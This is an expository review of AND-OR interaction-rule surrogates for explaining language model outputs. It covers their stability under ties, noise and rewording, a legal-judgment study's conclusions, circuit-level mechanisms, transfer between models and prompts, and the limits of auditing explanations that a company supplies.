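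Finding the same rules across models is better evidence than a match with the scores, because the rules could fail to recur. But recurrence doesn't show which of several equally well-fitting rule lists is right. If the search always breaks ties the same way, for example by favouring single-word rules, it will find the same rules for every model with similar scores.

Chen and colleagues built recurrence into the extraction. They analyse several models at once, give each its own split, and minimise

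Σ max |I(S)| + α · Σ |I(S)|

The first term takes the maximum over the models, so it counts only the strongest version of each rule. If one model uses a rule, the others can use a version no stronger without increasing this term. The search could therefore add redundant weaker rules without penalty, so the second term penalises every effect in every model, with α between 0 and 1.

In a test on one sentence, BERT-base and BERT-large shared 25 of their 50 strongest rules with this method, compared with 16 under the ordinary method. Two random lists of 50 would share about one. The gain was smaller for larger language models such as LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, which already had more rules in common.

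The increase from 16 to 25 is weak evidence that the shared rules are more faithful, because the new objective directly rewards sharing. A useful control would pair a trained model with an untrained one and measure how much their overlap rises.

The method also doesn't always resolve a tie. Suppose a second model has the same scores as the two-word example, except that both words together give 3 instead of 2. If both models use single-word rules, the second also needs an AND rule of 1, and the first term of the objective is 3. If both use an OR rule of 1, the first model needs an AND rule of 1 and the second needs an AND rule of 2, and the term is still 3. Using single-word rules for one model and the OR rule for the other raises the term to 4 or 5, depending on which model gets which. The objective therefore favors the same kind of rules for both models, but it doesn't determine whether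 the words act separately.

Searching for shared rules could also hide a rule that an auditor may be looking for, such as a bias that only one company's model picked up in training. Chen and colleagues would regard such a rule as a likely sign of overfitting because only one model has it.

Models can also share a mistaken rule. In the assault case where Andy has an axe and Bob has a shovel, "death" affects the verdict on Andy in both legal models (−1.04 in SaulLM and −0.43 in BAI-Law). Bob caused the death, so by the study's standards it should not affect the verdict on Andy in either model.

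### Noise and rewording

Rules on many words are also unstable because noise in the scores affects them more, as Chen and colleagues proved. Suppose each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prompt has ten units. The effect of an AND rule on five of them then has noise with a standard deviation of about 0.57. Even if none of the 252 possible five-word rules has a real effect, about 19 will appear to have one stronger than 1.0, the effect of the rule on "dull" and "truly". A new set of noisy scores would produce a different 19. For pairs, the standard deviation is only 0.2, so a false pair rule of that strength is very unlikely.

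Qin and colleagues measured how rules change when the prompt changes slightly. For each multiple-choice question they used five templates that differed only in formatting, and compared a rule's effect a under one template with its effect b under another:

|a − b| / ( (|a| + |b|) / 2 )

The measure of change in a rule's effect between the two templates is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. Averaged over all rules that were strong under at least one template, it ranged across the 50 models from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. The average would be 1.27 if every rule's effect kept its sign but grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5.

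When the new formatting changed the model's answer, about half of the strong rules reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept roughly the same effect. Yet Qin and colleagues report that surrogates using only the strongest 3% or 5% of the rules had very small errors over all masks.

They also paraphrased prompts and reordered instructions in open-ended tasks, and the comparisons between models came out the same way as before. Fine-tuned models were more stable than base models, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which use different parts of the network for different text, were less stable than ordinary ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt also improved stability.

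Some of the measured change may come from the method. A reworded prompt has a new score table, so the model may really respond differently, but the search for a split also restarts and could resolve a tie differently. Qin and colleagues also rescale the effects by the strongest rule in each list. If that rule doubles and the others stay the same, the others appear to halve, and each adds about 0.67 to the average. Extracting the rules twice from the same prompt with different starting values would show how much change comes from the search alone.

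Rules on many words changed most, and the factors that stabilised the models mainly helped rules on few words. Qin and colleagues call this unexpected and infer that models represent complex patterns unstably. Noise is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. For a 13-word question, their low-order group contains rules on up to four words, where the formula multiplies noise by at most 4. Their high-order group contains rules on nine or more words, where it multiplies noise by at least 23. If the rules on many words are mostly noise, improving the model will barely stabilise them.

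Noise is less likely to explain large changes in short rules. The four-word rule that nearly vanished when "Answers" became "ANSWERS" changed by 0.58. Noise would typically cause a change that large only if it were about 0.1 per score.

### What the legal study concludes from its rules

The legal study, which Chen and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, draws some of the strongest conclusions from AND-OR rules. It reports that over half of the rules behind the models' verdicts are unreasonable, even when the verdict is correct.

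The study covers four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and uses 100 cases per task. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled the ten phrases in each case as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden, and the majority decided each label. A forbidden phrase is one that should not count at all, such as a description of another person's crime. The annotators largely agreed, and in the three cases with published votes, at least 13 of the 16 chose the winning label for every phrase.

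However, the annotators never judged any rules. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, the study's earlier version, gives the formulas that did this:

- An AND rule is reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase. Otherwise its whole effect is unreliable.
- An OR rule's effect is divided equally among its phrases, and the share of the relevant phrases is reliable.

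"Over half" refers to the strength of the rules, not their number. The reliable share of that strength varies widely between cases. In the axe-and-shovel case, it is 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. In another assault case, where Andy throws a punch, it is 77% for both.

These percentages depend on the split. In the two-word example, suppose the first word is relevant and the second is not. The reliable share is then:

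| Label of the second word | List A (separate words) | List B (OR and AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 50% | 75% |
| Forbidden | 50% | 25% |

The choice of rule list can determine whether most of the strength counts as reliable, even when the model and labels are the same and the fit is perfect.

The same exchange is possible in the study's own cases if the search reached the minimum. In the punch case, SaulLM's list gives "threw a punch" an effect of 0.79 and "dissatisfaction" 0.30, and the study treats the "dissatisfaction" rule as a flaw. Moving 0.30 from each rule to the AND and OR rules on the pair gives another list with the same fit and the same sum. This removes the rule on "dissatisfaction" alone and moves 0.15 of the strength from unreliable to reliable. In the axe-and-shovel case, an exchange between "bit" and "with a shovel" would reduce the reliable share. The 3-point difference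 between the two models in that case is too small to interpret.

The study also finds that the models rely mostly on rules with few phrases, and presents this as a challenge to the view that they reason in long chains. The number of phrases in a rule can also depend on the split, since list A has rules with one phrase and list B has rules with two.

The evidence of occupational bias is stronger because it does not depend on any rule. Replacing "a judge" with "a volunteer" or "a programmer" changed SaulLM's answer in the robbery case, but replacing it with "a lawyer" or "a policeman" did not. But the claim that a particular three-phrase rule fell from 0.22 to 0.06 depends on the split. Hiding "with a shovel" and comparing the two scores is enough to show whether Bob's shovel affects the verdict on Andy.

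### Cancellation

Another finding of the legal study is that the rules largely cancel one another. It measures this by

1 − ( |sum of AND effects| + |sum of OR effects| ) / (sum of all absolute effects)

The result is 0 if all effects have the same sign. The table gives it for each model and dataset.

| Dataset | Qwen | DeepSeek | Legal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | 78% | 82% | 63% (BAI-Law) |
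| LeCaRD | 79% | 66% | 85% (BAI-Law) |
| LEVEN | 78% | 78% | 84% (BAI-Law) |
| LegalBench | 75% | 83% | 77% (SaulLM) |
| LexGLUE | 98% | 96% | 30% (SaulLM) |

The amount of cancellation depends on how each score is divided between the AND and OR parts, even though the model's scores stay the same. In the film review, it is 0% with the best split, 51% when each score is divided equally between the two parts, and 55% with AND rules alone. The researchers interpret cancellation as a sign of ambiguity in the model's judgment, but nothing in this review is ambiguous, since "dull" and "boring" both support the answer "negative". With AND rules, the cancellation comes from correcting for the overlap between the two words.

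A single-word rule works the same way whether we label it AND or OR, but the choice of label can change the measured cancellation. For the eight die rolls, the best split found earlier includes effects of +1 and −1 for two single words. The cancellation is between 57% and 86%, depending on which rule goes in which list.

Cancellation should vary less between tied splits than the reliable share does, because tied splits have the same sum of absolute effects. If the AND effects and the OR effects also have totals of the same sign in each split, cancellation does not change. An unfinished search is a bigger problem, because it leaves extra effects in the list that offset one another. It would be worth checking for such effects before concluding from the last row that SaulLM has much less conflicting evidence than the other two models.

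### A stability test

A fidelity test should therefore come with a test of how much the rules can change without making the fit worse. Most of it needs no new model runs:

1. **Repeat the search.** Extract the rules from the same score table with several random starting values. If the sums of absolute effects differ, the search has not finished. Using the same starting values each time proves nothing, because it simply repeats the same calculation.
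2. **Find each rule's range.** Hold the sum of absolute effects at its minimum and use linear programming to find the smallest and largest effect that each important rule can have.
3. **Change the input slightly.** Extract the rules again after reformatting or paraphrasing the background text. If the scores are estimates from repeated runs, do the same with a fresh set of runs on the original prompt.
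4. **Test the conclusion.** Recalculate any summary figure, such as the share of reliable strength, for the different lists, and report its range.

The second step gives these ranges for the film review:

| Rule | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| OR {1,2} dull, boring | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| AND {1,3} dull, truly | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| AND {1,2,3} all three | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| {3} truly | 0 | 0.1 |
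| AND {2,3} boring, truly | 0 | 0.1 |
| OR {1,2,3} any of the three | 0 | 0.1 |

All other rules have zero effect in every best split. The two main rules are stable, so the short explanation passes this part of the test. The rule that uses only "truly" is not stable, because an equally good list leaves it out. In the two-word example, all four rules can have any effect from 0 to 1, so reporting the result honestly would mean printing both lists.

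## What a good match does not establish

Even if a short list of rules fits the model's scores on every mask and no other list fits as well, this does not establish that the model computes its answer by these rules, that the rules hold for other prompts, that they describe the task, or that an outsider can trust them when a company supplies them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such inferences as a separate kind of error, in which researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another. Measuring fidelity more precisely doesn't correct this error, so each inference needs its own test.

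### Same scores, different mechanism

Two programs can produce the same score table in different ways. One might check whether a review contains "dull" or "boring" and add 2 if it finds either. Another might count how many of the two words are present, double the count and cap the result at 2. Both add 0 when the mask hides both words and 2 otherwise, so the same OR rule fits both perfectly. Someone would have to inspect the programs' code to find out that only one of them counts the words.

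A network can also contain an OR relation that the surrogate leaves out. Suppose two components both detect "dull", and either one is enough to raise the score by 2. Masking "dull" switches off both, so the surrogate contains a single-word rule for "dull" but not the OR relation between the components.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such relations inside GPT-2 small, an early language model. They studied its circuits, the parts of the network that carry out a particular task, such as working out which of two people receives a drink. For each text they made an altered version that changes the answer, and then searched the connections between components in two ways:

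- **Noising** starts from the original text and replaces the signal in one connection with the signal from the altered text. This finds every input to an AND gate, because losing one input disables the gate. It tends to miss inputs to an OR gate, because another input takes over.
- **Denoising** starts from the altered text and restores one original signal. Restoring a single input revives an OR gate but not an AND gate.

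Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates. Connections that both searches find belong to what the paper calls ADDER gates, where each input contributes separately. In the drink task, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, which suggests that these components back one another up. The AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

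These gates connect parts of the network, while AND-OR rules connect words in the prompt, so an OR rule is not evidence of an OR gate. The paper proves that a circuit needs only one input from each OR gate to match the model's output as well as possible. A search for the smallest matching circuit will therefore leave out the other inputs, which act as backups, even though the search is run inside the model. The paper's method cannot identify other types of gate, such as "exactly one of these", and it can mislabel connections if one search keeps many more of them than the other.

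Rewarding short explanations can make the mismatch worse. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines a tool that replaces parts of a network with a sparser approximation. The researchers tested it on a toy network whose computation they knew. The replacement reproduced the network's behaviour, but common sparsity penalties encouraged it to turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts.

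By design, every rule in an AND-OR surrogate maps words directly to a number. The surrogate therefore omits any intermediate steps in the model, and the number of words in a rule doesn't indicate how many steps the model took.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simpler example. A network converts each number in a list to its absolute value, treating every number separately. Olah trained a sparse replacement on data in which one list kept recurring. The replacement learned a feature for that list, although the network had none. The feature largely disappeared when the replacement was trained to respond to tiny input changes in the same way as the network. This remedy requires access to the network's internals. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

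To support a claim about mechanism, researchers have to intervene inside the model. For the OR rule in the film review, they could look for a component that responds when "dull" or "boring" is present, disable it, and check whether the score falls by about 2 on exactly the masks where the rule fires. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets a standard of this kind. To count as a faithful surrogate, a rule must agree with the model's outputs on held-out data in three ways. A fourth criterion excludes rules that match the intact network but depend on components they don't specify.

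A failed search for the mechanism is harder to interpret, because a backup may hide the effect of disabling one component. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns about a similar problem in safety testing. If researchers find no circuit for deception in a simplified copy of a model, they can't conclude that the copy or the original model has none.

### Explaining a closed model with an open one

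Someone who can't examine a commercial model might study an open model that gives the same answers. *Surrogate Fidelity*, which calls the open model the surrogate, tested this idea with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

The main test used yes-or-no questions about a passage. The researchers removed one sentence or word at a time and recorded the change in each model's log-odds. They measured agreement between two models by the squared correlation, which is 1 when a straight line converts one model's numbers exactly into the other's. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

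| Questions and removals | Agreement on scores | Agreement on effects of removal |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, removing sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All questions, removing words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer "true", removing sentences | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false", removing sentences | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

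Much of the models' agreement on scores arises because both separate "true" questions from "false" ones. In the first two rows, the models appear to agree much more on answers than on what drives them. Among questions with the same correct answer, most of that gap disappears, and it reverses when both models are right.

Still, agreement between models on the effects of removing sentences is below 0.6 in every row, while repeated measurements on the same models agreed at 0.913 or higher. An AND-OR list is a set of claims about what happens when words are removed, so agreement between two models' answers is a poor reason to transfer a list from one to the other.

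Similar internals are no better a guide. Attention patterns agree closely between open models, but one model's average attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's removal effects.

An open model can identify the passage sentence that most influences GPT-4o more reliably on some prompts than on others. Qwen 2.5-14B identified it 82% of the time when one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the other two-thirds of the prompts, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time.

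*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, with explanations from two Qwen models reaching over 90% fidelity compared with explanations made from GPT-4o itself. The two studies measure different things, so both results can be right. For its practical applications, the 2025 paper uses only open models that have passed a screening test.

The direct test is to run some of the masks on the closed model and compare its score changes with the rules' predictions. *Surrogate Fidelity* left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't provide the log-probabilities this test requires.

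### Applying the rules to other prompts

The masks of one prompt contain no information about what the same words do in another. Suppose a second review reads "never dull, never boring and truly funny", and the same three words are the units. The model's score for "negative" might be −2.5 with all three hidden and −3.0 with all three visible. The two rules from the first review add 3 to the score, so even with the constant adjusted to −2.5, the surrogate predicts 0.5 when all three are visible. Its error is 3.5 log-odds, although its R² on the first review was 0.988.

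Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied a milder form of this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified only part of each network's attention mechanism, then compared the simplified and original versions on familiar and unfamiliar data.

Their first networks learned to match brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The attention mechanism described each position by 32 numbers. Reducing these to as few as four left nearly 100% of the predictions unchanged on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original networks still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified ones often gave different answers, so someone who had studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

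Another simplification, which forced the network to attend only to the position with the highest attention score, made the opposite error. The simplified network matched the original on new patterns of the usual depth but did slightly better on more deeply nested brackets.

Somewhat larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code showed a similar gap. When the networks were trained on Java, their simplified and original versions agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component that appears to do this copying reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so unfamiliar data doesn't always reduce agreement.

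Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data used to build it, so it may drop a feature that is weak or rare there but essential on other inputs. They studied tiny networks, but the explanation applies equally to a surrogate built from one prompt. If "never" stays in the background or doesn't occur in the prompt, masking can't show how it affects "dull".

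Li and Zhang provide the best evidence that AND rules transfer between inputs. They tested whether one small dictionary of rules could explain many inputs of the same category. For example, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the network's score in each of five 3D models of motorbikes.

This is a weaker kind of transfer than prediction, because the dictionary fixes only which parts belong together, and the researchers recalculate the size of each effect for every input. Transfer is also easier with their data than with text, because a front wheel is the same part in every motorbike and a column in a table always has the same meaning. The third word of a prompt has no fixed role, and "dull" can describe a film, a knife or a pain.

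A strict test would freeze the rules and their effects, choose new prompts in advance, and measure R² on masked versions of those prompts. Adjusting the constant for each prompt is reasonable, since the background changes. The test should include prompts that use the words differently, such as the review with "never", and compare the rules with single-word weights carried over from the same original prompt. If the surrogate matches the new scores only after its effects are recalculated, the word groups may be general even though their effects are not.

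### Describing the task

A surrogate's rules may describe what a model does without describing what makes a good answer. *Faithful to What?* measures this difference for networks that predict numbers. It reports the linearity score, which is the linear surrogate's R² on the network's predictions. It also reports how well the surrogate, the network and a baseline linear model trained directly on the real outcomes predict those outcomes.

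| Data | Linearity score | Network's R² | Surrogate's R² | Baseline's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave-shaped curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The artificial curve is a sanity check, since no straight line can fit it. The insurance result is more interesting because the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but predicts real costs worse than the baseline does.

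Some of this comes from errors adding up. The network leaves 13% of the variation in costs unexplained, and the surrogate misses 8% of the variation in the network's predictions. If these errors were unrelated and the predictions varied about as much as the costs, the surrogate's R² would be about 0.8. The actual value of 0.67 means the errors partly reinforce each other.

The comparison also favours the baseline, because an ordinary linear regression has the smallest squared error of any linear model on its own training data. A linear surrogate can at best match it there, so the size of the gap is more surprising than the fact that the surrogate did worse. The paper's abstract mentions several cases of this kind, but its tables show only this one.

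A second experiment, on California house prices, shows that the same fidelity can accompany opposite results. The network was trained on areas in the middle 80% of the income range, and the test also included the poorest and richest tenths. The errors below are root mean squared errors measured against the real prices.

| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
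| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate predicts prices much worse than the network in the middle range but better than the network in the richest areas, where the network does badly. Its fidelity is nearly the same in both because fidelity compares the surrogate only with the network.

The same reasoning applies to AND-OR surrogates, even though they aren't linear in the words. The rule on "dull" and "truly" shows that the pair makes this model more confident in "negative". A single prompt has only one correct answer, so it can't show whether reviewers use "truly dull" in worse reviews than "dull".

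To test a claim about the task, researchers need many labelled prompts. They can use the rules to predict the labels and compare the result with that of a simple model trained directly on the same labels. If the simple model does better, it is a better starting point for learning about reviews. Expert judgment can also help, as in the legal study.

### Trusting an explanation that someone else supplies

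So far the person checking the surrogate has been able to run the model, but an applicant who receives a rejection and an explanation usually can't. The company controls both the model and the explanation, and people can manipulate explanation methods to get the results they want.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders can detect bad explanations by pooling the explanations they receive. Their auditor sees a random sample of inputs, along with the model's decision on each and the explanation for that decision. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model inside that region.

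An explanation counts as bad if its classifier disagrees with the model on at least a fraction γ of the data in its region. To estimate how many explanations are bad, the auditor needs to see other inputs in the same regions.

The difficulty depends on locality, written λ, which is the share of all data that falls in the smallest region. If a region covers one applicant in a million, the auditor has to see about a million applicants to expect one more who can test that explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this problem has no clever way around it. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations on which the method fails at least a third of the time when the number of inputs is no more than

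c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

Here c₀ and c₁ are positive constants. The auditor allows a margin ε₁ around the threshold γ and an error ε₂ in the estimated share of bad explanations, and ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. When ε is small, the bound grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of inputs of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/( λ · γ² · ε₁² )

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With γ and both tolerances at 0.1, this is about a million inputs if the smallest region covers 1% of the data, and ten billion if it covers one part in a million.

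Regions can be far smaller than that. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere has a ball-shaped region and is wrong on less than a sixth of the data in it, the region covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 dimensions, that is about 6 × 10^−48.

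The theorem doesn't apply directly to AND-OR rules, because it concerns yes-or-no classifiers and data with at least one continuously varying feature. But the obstacle is at least as serious for prompts. The rules cover masked versions of one text, and other users will almost never send those versions. The decisions and explanations those users receive are therefore almost no help in checking whether the rules are right.

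An auditor who can choose the masks can catch some wrong explanations that match the model's score on the full prompt. Suppose a company explains the film review by a constant of −1 and a single rule that adds 3 for "truly". This predicts 2.0 for the full prompt, as the two-rule surrogate does, and no collection of other reviews would expose it. But when the auditor hides "truly", the company's explanation predicts −1.0, while the model's score is 1.0.

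Checking every mask of this prompt takes only eight calls. For longer prompts the auditor can check a random sample of masks, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on how rare the prompt is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg don't analyse an auditor who can do this, though they argue that a third party with more access to the model could overcome the problem. They also consider a successful audit necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explanation can match the model and still mislead people in other ways.

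For such an audit, auditors need access to the model's scores and the exact set-up behind the company's rules. They also need to know that the model they are querying is the one that made the original decision. Zero-knowledge proofs may help here, because they let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (2025) applies such proofs to explanations of confidential models.
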